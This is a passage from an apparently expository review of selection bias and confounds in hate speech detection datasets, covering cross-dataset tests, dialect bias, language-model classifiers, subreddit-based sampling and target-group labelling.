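To reduce the distortion from author selection, Arango and colleagues allowed each user at most 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from the 2017 Davidson dataset. Two classifiers trained on the new mixture did better on HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants from a 2019 competition. F1 for the hateful class rose from 21 to 53 for one and from 22 to 62 for the other.

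Much of that gain came from flagging more tweets. Since 42% of the HatEval tweets are hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 59 for the hateful class. F1 for harmless tweets fell from 74 to 50 and from 73 to 46, and macro F1 rose by only four and seven points. The share of hateful tweets in the training data had also risen from 32% to 42%, so even that smaller gain cannot all be attributed to the limit on tweets per user.

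### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A confound in one dataset is unlikely to recur in another that a different team collected by different means. Wiegand and colleagues therefore recommend training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another, and they did this with all six datasets they studied. In the table, each row is a training set and each column is a test set. Bold figures are scores for classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset.

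| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem and Hovy | Kumar | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 69.7 |
| Founta | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 | 65.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 | 58.4 |
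| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** | 62.6 |

The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data lost 22 points on average, more than any other, which is consistent with confounds having inflated its score of 80.5. But the classifier trained on the Kumar data lost only eight points, although that dataset's creators had also selected posts by topic, so the damage varies considerably between datasets.

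A classifier may do well on a second dataset only because the same shortcut works on both. This may explain the high scores of the Kaggle and Founta classifiers on each other's data. Abuse in both datasets is mostly explicit, so a classifier that had learned little more than a list of swear words would do well on either. On the three datasets with more veiled abuse, both classifiers scored between 60 and 66.

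A low score across datasets is also ambiguous, because annotators may have used different definitions. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*. They studied a dataset whose creators had searched for one sentence pattern, in which a group's name is the subject of a negative verb. Three simple classifiers had F1 scores of 71 to 74 on that dataset but only 51 to 59 on tweets with more varied sentences.

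The varied tweets also attacked other groups, which could have caused the drop. When Parent and colleagues counted only the hateful tweets about groups in the training data, the scores were 52 to 65, so the change of target explains only part of the drop. Adding a fifth of the varied tweets to the training data raised the scores to between 65 and 71. Parent and colleagues conclude that the search pattern had biased the data. That is plausible, but different people labelled the two datasets, so the classifiers would have learned the habits of the varied tweets' annotators along with new sentence patterns.

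### Whether the source matters more than the method

The six datasets came from Wikipedia, Twitter, Facebook and elsewhere, so some of the differences between them could be due to the platform. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to remove this problem by drawing both kinds of sample from the same source. They used two sources, the Kaggle collection of Wikipedia comments and 1.8 million posts from a platform called Civil Comments. From each they drew three random samples of 20,000 posts and three samples of the same size containing topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They then trained and tested a classifier within each sample. The F1 scores for the abusive class were:

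| Source | Random samples | Topic samples | Difference between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 65.6 | 52.0 | 13.6 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 | 4.8 |
| Difference between sources | 31.9 | 23.1 | |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the source has more influence than the selection method. The figures support this, since changing the source moved F1 by 23 to 32 points, while changing the method moved it by 5 to 14. But Razo and Kübler also describe the difference between methods as only about one point. That is roughly true for non-abusive posts, which make up over 90% of every sample in the table, but not for the abusive posts that a classifier is supposed to find.

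Wiegand and colleagues found more veiled abuse in datasets selected by topic, but a check by Razo and Kübler suggests that the difference comes from the source of the comments. To separate open from veiled abuse, they used a hand-checked list of 151 abusive words. They found such a word in 64% of the abusive Wikipedia comments in a random sample and 65% in a topic sample. For Civil Comments, the figures were 32% and 39%. Topic selection therefore brought in no more veiled abuse than random selection from the same source.

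However, neither source was a random sample of a platform. The Wikipedia collection already contained extra comments by blocked users, so even the "random" samples were boosted. The researchers found it "unclear" how the Civil Comments posts had been collected and assumed some form of boosted random sampling. Picking posts on a topic from such a pool is also a much milder form of selection than searching all of Twitter for a television show.

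More importantly, they tested every classifier on posts from the same sample it had trained on. The scores show how hard each sample is to classify, but a confound would raise them. One of their own results may be an example of this. When they narrowed the topic to posts containing the word "Trump", F1 for the abusive class rose from 28.9 to 38.9. Some of the rise is probably due to a larger share of abusive posts (13.6% instead of 9.3%), but the narrow topic may also have made the test easier. The study doesn't contradict the football result, because it contains no comparable test on outside posts.

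### Measuring selection bias without labels

PMI requires labels, so a team can use it only after paying for annotation. Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, developed two measures that need only the posts and a list of search words. They work as follows:

1. A program called a topic model sorts the words of the dataset into topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same posts.
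2. A second program rates how similar in meaning each topic word is to each search word.
3. The first measure, B1, averages all these ratings within each topic and then across topics.
4. The second, B2, takes only the highest rating in each topic and averages those.

For example, an invented topic might contain the words "mosque" and "parking", and the search words might be "Muslims" and "immigrants". If "mosque" has similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 to the two search words, and "parking" has 0.1 and 0.2, then B1 is the average of the four, 0.35, and B2 is the highest, 0.7. A high B1 means the dataset as a whole is close to the search words, while a high B2 means most topics contain at least one word close to a search word.

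Ousidhoum and colleagues applied the measures to eleven datasets in seven languages. For one English and one Arabic dataset, they compared a general list of search words with the list the creators had used, and the scores differed by at most 0.03. They take this as a sign that hate speech datasets resemble each other even when their creators searched for different things. If so, testing on a second dataset is a less independent check than it seems.

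But the measures might be too coarse to detect the difference. The score also depends on settings such as the number of topics. B1 for the French dataset was 0.34 with two topics, 0.21 with seven and 0.37 with a hundred. Without the score of a random sample in the same language, it is hard to say whether 0.3 is high. The measures are more useful for comparing successive rounds of one collection, which is one of the uses Ousidhoum and colleagues propose. A team could compute them after each search and change its search words if the new posts are still too similar to the old ones.

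### Dialect

Keywords can also select people by the way they speak. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and applied each classifier to two other collections of tweets. One contained 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and the other 14.5 million by users whose language was typical of white Americans. An earlier team had identified the two kinds of language by matching tweets' locations with census data.

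Some of the shares that the classifiers flagged were:

| Training data | Label | African-American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
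| Waseem and Hovy | Racist | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |

These tweets had no abuse labels, so the table shows how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets, not how often they were wrong. Still, the researchers had expected more racism and hate speech in the white-aligned tweets, and only in the last row did the classifiers flag those tweets more often.

Keyword selection can overrepresent a dialect before any annotator reads a post. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 tweets are in African-American English, and that a search list includes a word that speakers of the dialect often use among friends. If the list matches 5% of the tweets in the dialect and 1% of the others, the dataset will contain 500 tweets in the dialect and 900 others. The dialect's share rises from 10% of the original tweets to about 36% of the dataset.

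All 500 of those tweets also contain a listed word. If that word is a swear word, annotators may correctly label most of the tweets offensive. The training data then has no tweets in the dialect without such a word, so the classifier cannot learn that the label depends on the word and not on the grammar. According to Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, something similar happened in the 2017 dataset. Its search list had thousands of terms, but those common in African-American English occurred more often on Twitter than the others, so the search collected too many tweets in the dialect.

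Annotator bias is a separate problem from selection, since it would affect even a random sample. Annotators who do not know a writer's dialect may mistake a friendly remark for an insult. Razo and Kübler describe an experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators labelled fewer tweets in African-American English as abusive when they were first made to think about the writer's dialect and race. The tweets were the same, so selection could not have caused the change.

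A team can detect the selection effect by comparing the dialect's share of the dataset with its share of posts on the platform, and can reduce it by adding random posts in the dialect. Neither step would correct biased labels. For that, the team would need different annotators or better instructions.

The five datasets do not show how much of the bias comes from how tweets were selected and how much from how they were labelled. One dataset consists of tweets from Waseem and Hovy's search that feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled. A classifier trained on it still flagged tweets in African-American English as sexist twice as often as the other tweets. The search could have caused this, or the activists could have shared the bias of other annotators. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber favour the second explanation.

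They also limited the comparison to tweets that contained the same word. For one common sexist insult, the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data labelled 7.4% of the tweets in African-American English as hateful and 2.7% of the others. The gap narrowed in most of these comparisons, so differences in vocabulary explain only part of the disparity.

### Whether language models learn the same confounds

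Most of these experiments used simple programs that count words. Large language models have already learned a great deal about language from other text. People either prompt them, by describing the task and asking for an answer, or fine-tune them, by training them further on a labelled dataset. Fine-tuning exposes the model to any confounds in that dataset.

In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on the 2017 Davidson data, HatEval and HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. BERT, a small language model from 2018, averaged 0.672 when they fine-tuned it on one dataset and tested it on another. Llama 3, a larger model that they only prompted,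 averaged 0.874.

HatEval provides a more specific test. Certain hashtags and terms go with hate at different rates in its official training and test files, so a classifier that relies on them should do worse on the test file. Shubeli and colleagues took BERT models trained on another dataset and trained them further on HatEval's training file, using labels from Llama 3 and 2,000 human labels. They then tested them on other tweets from the training file and on the official test file:

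| Classifier | AUC, training file | AUC, official test file |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first trained on Davidson | 0.871 | 0.657 |
| BERT, first trained on HateXplain | 0.865 | 0.683 |
| Llama 3, prompted | 0.799 | 0.763 |

The fine-tuned models' scores fell by about 0.2, and the prompted model's by less than 0.04. This would be expected if BERT had learned which hashtags appear with hate speech in the training file, though the two files may also differ in other ways.

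Larger fine-tuned models show signs of the same weakness. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on a mix of 36 English datasets. It averaged 70.3 over 17 tasks, against 55.3 for GPT-5-mini, which they prompted but did not fine-tune. But on the official HatEval test for hate speech, the fine-tuned model scored 56.8 and GPT-5-mini 66.8, even though the 36 datasets included HatEval's training file. They also report substantial improvements on unfamiliar kinds of data, so mixing many datasets probably weakens each one's confounds without removing them.

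Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, tested fine-tuned models of up to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning usually gave the best results on the dataset used for training, but the scores held up less well on other datasets. Their alternative asks a language model ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group or only quotes someone else's hate speech. A simple decision tree, trained on the dataset's labels, then uses the answers to classify the post. This method was less accurate on the training dataset but more stable across datasets. One likely reason is that the tree receives only the answers, so it cannot learn to associate the word "football" with abuse.

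A prompted model is not fine-tuned on a dataset's labels, so it cannot learn the dataset's confounds from them, but the dataset may have been in its original training text. Shubeli and colleagues checked this for OLMo, whose training text is public, and found between a third and three fifths of the benchmark test posts in it. On a different dataset, with the posts that matched OLMo's training text removed, the model still had an AUC of 0.870, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of its success.

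Prompted models also make errors. Llama 3 disagreed with the human label on 35% of the HateXplain posts it classified with confidence. In 99% of these disagreements, it labelled the post hateful and the annotators did not. Slurs or group names may have triggered the hateful label, or the model may have applied a broader definition of hate than the annotators did.

Prompting a large model also costs more per post. *Self-Train, Then Buy* therefore uses Llama 3 only to label training data. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) likewise treats small fine-tuned models as the practical choice. Confounds in the training data remain a serious problem for these small models.

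### Checks in order

The following checks start with the cheapest. The first two need no classifier.

1. **List the words most tied to each label.** Compute the PMI of every word that occurs in at least ten posts and read the top 100 for each label. Names, hobbies, places and dialect spellings near the top of the hateful list are warning signs. If there are only a few such words, Wiegand and colleagues suggest drawing more posts that contain them at random. In the Harlowbridge data, 150 more posts about parking, all harmless, would lower the PMI of "parking" from 2 to 0.1.

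2. **Count posts per author, separately for each label.** If a few people wrote most of the hateful posts, limit the number from each. It is best to do this while collecting, because a limit applied afterwards can be expensive. The limit of 250 tweets cut Waseem and Hovy's data from 14,949 tweets to 5,576. Many public datasets leave out authors altogether, and HatEval's organisers declined to share theirs, partly for reasons of privacy. A random code for each author would be enough for this check.

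3. **Remove the search words and retrain.** A large drop in F1 means that the classifier depended on them. Since some search words may be slurs, remove the harmless topic words from the first check in a separate run. A small drop is not proof that all is well, because the classifier may recognise the topic from other words.

4. **Split by author.** Put all of a person's posts in either the training data or the test data, and do so before copying posts or computing anything from the whole dataset. If one person wrote nearly all the posts in a class, the only solution is to collect more from other people. The same kind of split works for subreddits, which can be confounds too.

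5. **Test on another dataset.** Choose one with a similar definition of hate but different search words, and preferably a different selection method. Compare the result with the score of a classifier trained on that second dataset, since some datasets are harder than others. To find out how the classifier would do on a platform, test it on random posts from there as well.

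## How selection by subreddit distorts a dataset

A team that collects posts from hostile subreddits doesn't need a word list, so it avoids the confounds that search words create. But if one subreddit supplies most of the hateful posts, anything else its members have in common can become a confound.

### What else the members share

The most obvious distortion comes from a subreddit's topic. *A Web of Hate* (Saleem, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) compares subreddits that attack a group with subreddits that support it. It lists the fifteen most characteristic words of FatPeopleHate, which mocked fat people until Reddit banned it, and of LoseIt, where people discuss losing weight. Thirteen words are on both lists, including "calorie", "diet" and "eating". In a dataset with posts from FatPeopleHate but none from LoseIt, "calorie" would look like a sign of hate.

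Members of a subreddit also share slang. Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, give the example of "autistic", an insult on most of Reddit that members of r/wallstreetbets use to describe themselves. They also trained BERT models to recognise comments from the subreddits of five ethnic communities by their text alone. At a strict threshold, each model recognised between 52% and 64% of its own community's comments, and usually mistook less than 10% of another community's comments for its own community's. A classifier can therefore often identify the community from the wording, so removing subreddit names from a dataset doesn't remove the confound.

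Each subreddit also has its own moderators, who decide which posts stay up. Some rules are common to most of Reddit. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* identifies eight such rules and presents a dataset drawn from over two million comments that moderators removed from 100 subreddits. Other rules vary by subreddit, as does the effort moderators put into enforcing them.

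A few very active members can write much of a small subreddit's content, which makes authorship another confound. Many hostile subreddits also lean to one side politically.

### How the community becomes tied to the label

The link is strongest when a team takes its hateful posts from hostile subreddits and its harmless ones from elsewhere. Saleem and colleagues also used the subreddit in place of a label. They counted every comment from three hostile subreddits as hateful, which gave them almost two million examples without paying an annotator. For harmless examples, they took 460,000 random comments from the rest of Reddit.

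The training labels came from the communities where comments were posted, on the reasoning that a community that exists to denigrate a group shows through its own comments what hateful speech is. Classifiers trained on these data matched the labels on 77% to 81% of test comments. Because the test labels also came from the communities, these figures measure how often a classifier recognised where a comment was from.

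Saleem and colleagues admit that the labels contain errors. When they read some of the comments that the classifier got "wrong", they found that many of the supposedly hateful ones it had missed were ordinary chat, such as a complaint that banning IP addresses achieves nothing. They conclude that the classifier is probably better than its score. That may be true of the missed comments, but the same kind of chat was also labelled as hateful in the training data. More of the classifier's false alarms were on harmless comments than on racist ones from other subreddits.

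They also report that the method beats keyword selection. Classifiers trained on posts with and without certain keywords were right only 53% to 70% of the time on the Reddit data. The comparison is unfair because the test again measured how well classifiers identified the community a comment came from, and the keyword classifiers, unlike the others, had not been trained to do that.

Leaving out some communities can also distort a dataset. Members of a group often use the slurs that others use against them, to reclaim the word, describe abuse they have suffered or ask someone to stop. If a dataset's slurs come only from hostile subreddits, nearly all of them will be labelled hateful, and a classifier trained on it cannot learn to recognise other uses.

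Other posts are missing because moderators removed them before the team collected its data. Suppose two subreddits each receive 1,000 posts, of which 50 are hateful. Moderators remove 45 of the hateful posts from the first subreddit and 5 from the second. The team then finds 5 hateful posts among the remaining 955 in the first (0.5%) and 45 among 995 in the second (4.5%). Users wrote the same number of hateful posts in both, but the rate in the second now appears nearly nine times as high. Most of the hateful posts in the dataset will come from the second subreddit and reflect the slang and topics common there.

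When Reddit bans a subreddit, datasets collected afterwards may contain none of its posts. Saleem and colleagues could study banned subreddits because they used an archive copied before the bans.

### A high score without reading a post

Suppose a team labels 1,000 posts from a hostile subreddit, 700 of them hateful, and 1,000 posts from a general one, 50 of them hateful. A rule based only on the subreddit's name, which labels every post from the hostile subreddit hateful and every other post harmless, would correctly classify 700 posts from the hostile subreddit and 950 from the general one, or 82.5% of the total.

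By comparison, an imperfect classifier that does read the posts flags 60% of the hateful posts and 10% of the harmless ones in each subreddit. The table also gives the AUC, which measures how well a program ranks hateful posts above harmless ones (ties count as half).

| | Rule that reads the name | Classifier that reads the post |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 82.5% | 78.8% |
| F1 for hate, all posts | 0.80 | 0.68 |
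| AUC, all posts | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, hostile subreddit | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Accuracy, general subreddit | 95.0% | 88.5% |
| AUC, hostile subreddit | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AUC, general subreddit | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The rule performs best on every measure when all 2,000 posts are scored together. It does worse only when the team calculates the AUC within each subreddit. The rule gives every post in a subreddit the same score, so it cannot rank a hateful post above a harmless one. Its AUC there is 0.50, the same as guessing.

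Accuracy within each subreddit does not expose the rule, because giving every post the subreddit's more common label is right most of the time. In the general subreddit, the rule is usually right even though its recall is zero. A team should therefore use the AUC, or report recall together with the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags.

Real classifiers usually fall somewhere between the two columns. If a classifier's AUC is 0.90 on the whole dataset but around 0.65 within most subreddits, much of its apparent skill comes from telling subreddits apart. Small subreddits have too few hateful posts for a reliable AUC, so averaging over many of them is better than relying on any one.

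### Testing on unfamiliar subreddits

A second test puts all posts from each subreddit in either the training data or the test data. The rule in the example would have no information about a new subreddit, so it would have to give all its posts the same label. A classifier that had learned the slang of the hostile subreddit would also do worse, unless the new subreddit used the same slang.

Saleem and colleagues trained classifiers on one hostile subreddit and tested them on another, using random comments as the harmless examples. Accuracy was 51% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the classifiers found between 22% and 41% of the comments from the unfamiliar hostile subreddit.

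However, the three subreddits attacked different groups: black people, fat people and women. A classifier could learn a great deal about racism and still fail to recognise contempt for fat people. Saleem and colleagues favour this explanation and conclude that training data must cover the target. When they kept the target the same and tested on Voat, a Reddit competitor, accuracy was 74% to 82%. But the Voat communities had the same names as those on Reddit and probably some of the same members, so their slang would have been familiar too. Separating the two explanations would require several hostile subreddits that attack the same group and have few members in common.

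Results from the Contextual Abuse Dataset are more encouraging. Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, kept a few of its 16 subreddits out of the training data and found no clear difference in how their classifiers performed on those subreddits and on the rest. One likely reason is that the abusive and harmless comments came from the same communities, often from the same conversations, so the community was a poor clue to whether a comment was abusive. The evidence is limited, though, because they held out only a few subreddits and even the best classifier had a macro F1 of 0.455, which left little room for performance to drop.

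### Slurs in hostile and supportive subreddits

Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) designed the Slur-Corpus to include the communities that other datasets leave out. For *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, they searched an archive of Reddit comments from 2007 to 2019 for three slurs, one each against gay men, black people and transgender people, and found 2.6 million comments.

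To choose among these, they listed subreddits that were hostile to each group, supportive of it or neutral. They judged each subreddit by its name, description, rules and moderation, and by the scores of its comments containing slurs. They also included no more than five comments from any one author. The finished corpus has 39,811 comments from 2,691 subreddits. Two annotators labelled each comment, and the researchers settled disagreements.

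Every comment contains one of the three words, but only 51.6% are derogatory. Most of the others discuss, quote or condemn the slur. In 1,998 comments the word means something else, for example when car enthusiasts use it as short for "transmission". Only 553 comments reclaim a slur.

In Kurrek and colleagues' dataset, the share of comments labelled derogatory varied greatly between subreddits. Among the 50 subreddits with the most comments, the hostile ones had mostly derogatory comments, the supportive ones had few, and general ones such as "politics" were fairly evenly split. The selection method may have exaggerated these differences. Kurrek and colleagues took the comments with the most extreme or highest scores in each subreddit, apparently based on users' votes. Members presumably vote for comments that match their subreddit's hostile or supportive attitude, so a random sample would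 probably be more mixed.

The same researchers then tested whether a classifier does better if it knows the subreddit. For *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2022), they fine-tuned BERT on the comments alone and again with the subreddit's name attached to each comment. Accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.3%. The table shows what share of each kind of comment the two versions called derogatory:

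| Use of the slur, according to annotators | Comments | BERT | BERT with subreddit name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Discussed, quoted or condemned | 16,729 | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Word with another meaning | 1,998 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 47.2% | 39.6% |

The largest improvement was for reclaimed slurs, where false alarms fell by 7.6 percentage points, or about 42 of the 553 comments. Even with the name, the classifier got two in five of these comments wrong.

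The small rise in accuracy also hides many changes in both directions. The name corrected 1,364 mistakes and introduced 1,067 new ones.

### Needed context or a shortcut

One possible explanation for the improvement is that a comment's meaning depends partly on the community where it was posted. A slur in a subreddit for gay men is more likely to be a joke among friends than the same slur in a subreddit that mocks them, so a reader would want to know which subreddit it came from.

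Annotators can misjudge comments when they lack context about the author or community. Kurrek and colleagues took 100 comments labelled derogatory from a subreddit where transgender people parody discussions of transgender topics. When they relabelled the comments with access to the author's history and the surrounding conversation, 44 labels changed. *Abusive Language Through the Lens of Online Communities* (Saleem, 2021) reports that information about the community reduced false alarms by both human annotators and classifiers. In a small study by Khalid and colleagues, community members disagreed with most of the classifier and annotator decisions they reviewed.

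The other explanation is that the classifier uses the subreddit's name as a shortcut. A classifier that learned how often each subreddit's comments were derogatory could flag more comments from hostile subreddits and fewer from supportive ones. This would reduce false alarms on reclaimed slurs without making the classifier any better at telling them from derogatory ones. It would also make the classifier more likely to miss an attack on a transgender person in a supportive subreddit, where it might do particular harm.

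Kurrek and colleagues found that the newly detected derogatory comments came largely from hostile subreddits and the newly cleared harmless ones from supportive subreddits. We would expect this under both explanations. The 1,067 new mistakes would better distinguish them, because if the subreddit name was a shortcut, most of these mistakes should be derogatory comments in supportive subreddits and harmless comments in hostile ones. Kurrek and colleagues do not report where the mistakes occurred.

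Another result slightly favours the first explanation. The researchers also added the subreddit's name to a simple classifier that weighs words separately. There, the name can only raise or lower the scores of all the subreddit's comments by a similar amount, which is how a shortcut would work. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 80.0%. It flagged fewer reclaimed slurs but missed more derogatory comments. BERT, which can interpret the wording differently depending on the name, did become more accurate. However, the name was one of a great many features in the simple classifier and may have carried little weight.

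The study cannot show whether the classifier learned something general about supportive communities or only the names of particular ones, because the same subreddits were in the training and test data. The researchers divided the comments into five parts and deliberately spread each subreddit evenly across them. Testing the classifier on subreddits that were not in the training data would distinguish between the two explanations.

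Another version of the classifier could help with subreddits that are not in its training data. It also receives the names of the five most similar subreddits, measured by how many active users they share with the post's own subreddit. A post from a new forum for gay men would then come with the names of similar forums that are in the training data. This version did about as well as the one given a single name (89.2% accuracy), but the extra names could add little for subreddits already in the training data.

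Either explanation might justify using the subreddit name to moderate subreddits that a team already has labelled comments from, as long as the team checks for missed attacks within supportive subreddits. But the improvement from 88.6% to 89.3% is not evidence that the name would help a classifier meant for all of Reddit.

### How three other datasets chose their subreddits

Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, chose subreddits from a *Vice* article that listed toxic ones. Reddit had already removed three, so the researchers used the other ten. They took the 200 most prominent submissions at the time from each subreddit, searched the comments for hate keywords and collected the conversation around each match. Annotators labelled 5,257 of the 22,324 comments (24%) as hate speech.

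Collecting whole conversations helps because the harmless comments come from the same subreddits and discussions as the hateful ones. But a conversation was included only if someone in it used a keyword, so the dataset also has the confounds of keyword selection.

Vidgen and colleagues selected posts for the Contextual Abuse Dataset by subreddit, without using keywords. They combined the *Vice* list with two lists compiled by Reddit users and with every subreddit mentioned during 2018 on AgainstHateSubreddits, a forum that documents hate on Reddit. This gave 117 candidates. They dropped any that had a clear political ideology, attacked only one group or had no recent activity, which left 16.

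The first two exclusions make it harder for a classifier to infer the label from political vocabulary or from a single target group. They also remove communities where hate is probably common. From the remaining subreddits, Vidgen and colleagues sampled 1,394 conversation threads and had annotators read each one in order. About 10% of the labels were for abuse directed at an identity, such as a religion or gender, and 80% were neutral.

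*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) scored 6,000 comments from −1 (supportive) to 1 (offensive), without a separate label for hate speech. Half of the comments came from six subreddits chosen for their range of topics, including AskReddit and worldnews. A quarter came from ChangeMyView, where people debate controversial opinions, and a quarter from random subreddits. Within each part, two thirds of the comments were chosen because they contained strongly negative or agitated words.

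None of the named subreddits is a hate community, so a classifier could gain less by recognising which subreddit a comment came from. However, Hada and colleagues skipped comments that users had deleted or moderators had removed. In well-moderated subreddits, the skipped comments probably included many of the most offensive ones.

Users can score a classifier within each subreddit, or hold subreddits out, only if they know where each comment came from:

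| Dataset | Source communities | Subreddit published for each comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Slur-Corpus | Hostile, supportive and general | Yes |
| Qian and colleagues | Ten from a list of toxic subreddits | Not among the contents the paper lists |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | 16 likely to contain abuse | Yes |
| Ruddit | Six by topic, ChangeMyView and random ones | No, only comment and post IDs |

With an ID, a user may be able to look up the subreddit, provided that the comment is still available somewhere.

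### Shared lists and political skew

Kurrek and colleagues also based their list of hostile subreddits on the *Vice* article. Three of the four datasets in the table therefore started partly from the same thirteen subreddits, and all three include comments from TumblrInAction and ImGoingToHellForThis. A classifier that does well on two of them may do so because it has learned the habits of communities that appear in both. Before using one dataset to check a classifier trained on another, a team should compare their lists of subreddits and exclude any shared ones from the test data.

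The lists also lean right politically. Qian and colleagues' ten subreddits include The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and several where men complain about women or feminism, but no comparable left-wing forum. One of the lists used for the Contextual Abuse Dataset was explicitly of "reactionary/fascist" subreddits. The dataset's creators dropped clearly political communities, which would have removed some of this skew.

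The researchers who compiled these subreddit lists looked for hate where they expected it, and they may have been right about where most of it is. But a dataset built this way cannot show how hate is distributed across the political spectrum, because left-wing posts had little chance of being included. It also ties right-wing vocabulary to the hateful label. A classifier trained on it might flag a conservative's post about taxes and miss an antisemitic post written in left-wing terms.

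The choice of sources also affects which target groups appear in the data. A dataset that draws heavily on forums about feminism will have many attacks on women, and perhaps too few on other groups to train or test a classifier. Vidgen and Derczynski cite a review which found that abuse datasets are systematically biased towards certain types and targets of abuse.

Labels can partly separate hate speech from other abuse in the same subreddit. The Contextual Abuse Dataset has separate categories for abuse of people's identities and abuse of their affiliations, such as a political party or a profession. An insult to "leftists" therefore doesn't count as hate speech just because it comes from a subreddit that also contains racism.

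### Weakening the link between community and label

The most direct remedy is to take hateful and harmless posts from the same subreddits in similar proportions. From the 2,000 posts in the invented example, a team could keep 300 hateful and 300 harmless posts from the hostile subreddit, and 50 of each from the general one. The rule that uses only the subreddit's name would then be right half the time. But the team would discard 1,300 labelled posts, 400 of them hateful.

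Another option is to keep every post and give some more weight in training. Each harmless post in the hostile subreddit would count 2.3 times (700 ÷ 300), and each hateful post in the general subreddit 19 times (950 ÷ 50). This requires no extra labelling, but a classifier may memorise the 50 posts that are weighted so heavily. Labelling more posts from the general subreddit would help, even if only one in twenty is hateful. Either way, only the training data should be balanced, because the test data need the same proportions as the posts the classifier will be used on.

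A dataset balanced between two subreddits still lacks uses of language that neither contains. A team that collects posts containing slurs should add supportive communities for each group the slurs target, and someone who knows those communities should help choose them. Kurrek and colleagues found their subreddits by hand and warn that this overlooks small ones. They suggest using their map of about 10,400 subreddits, which is based on shared users, to find the neighbours of communities already on the list.

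The same map could improve the test on unfamiliar subreddits. After Reddit banned FatPeopleHate, users created alternatives, several of which Saleem lists. If FatPeopleHate is in the training data and one of its successors is in the test data, the classifier is tested on posts by largely the same people it was trained on. Subreddits that share many users should therefore be kept together, either in the training data or in the test data.

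## Labelling which group a post attacks

A team can add search words or subreddits to change which groups the hateful posts in its dataset attack, but it needs target labels to check whether this worked. Without them, the team can't tell how many of 1,000 hateful posts attack Muslims.

### Targets that creators name, plan for and actually collect

Yu and colleagues began with 2,533 papers from three academic databases and kept 341, which introduced the 492 datasets in their review. They distinguish three kinds of target:

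- Conceptualised targets are the groups that creators name in their definition of hate.
- Operationalised targets are the groups that creators take practical steps to capture, for example with search words or target labels.
- Detected targets are the groups that turn up in the finished data, whether or not anyone planned for them.

Suppose a second team in Harlowbridge defines hate speech as attacks on people for their race, religion or gender. Its search list names only religious groups, and its annotators label only attacks on religions. The finished dataset contains attacks on Muslims and on pensioners. The conceptualised targets are race, religion and gender, the only operationalised target is religion, and the detected targets are religion and age. Someone who chose the dataset for its definition would expect it to include attacks on women, but it contains none.

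Of the 492 datasets, 178 (36%) have no conceptualised or operationalised target. Among the others, the most common targets are race (188 datasets), gender (172), religion (158), sexuality (110) and political affiliation (92). Age, body image, class and disability are rare. The most common target is race in English and German datasets, gender in Spanish and French ones, and religion in Arabic and Turkish ones, so merging datasets across languages also changes the mix of targets.

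Yu and colleagues searched broadly, which partly explains why 36% of the datasets name no target. Only 138 of all the datasets are about hate speech specifically, while others cover cyberbullying, offensiveness or general toxicity. There is no particular reason to label a target group in a dataset of schoolyard insults, for example, so the share that name no target is probably lower among hate speech datasets.

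The remaining 64% do not all have target labels either. Yu and colleagues found it hard to tell conceptualised targets from operationalised ones in many papers, so they merged the two when counting all 492 datasets. A dataset is therefore included in the 64% even if its creators mention religion just once, in their definition.

They did separate the two kinds for 15 widely cited English datasets:

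| | Operationalised | Not operationalised |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualised | 3 | 7 |
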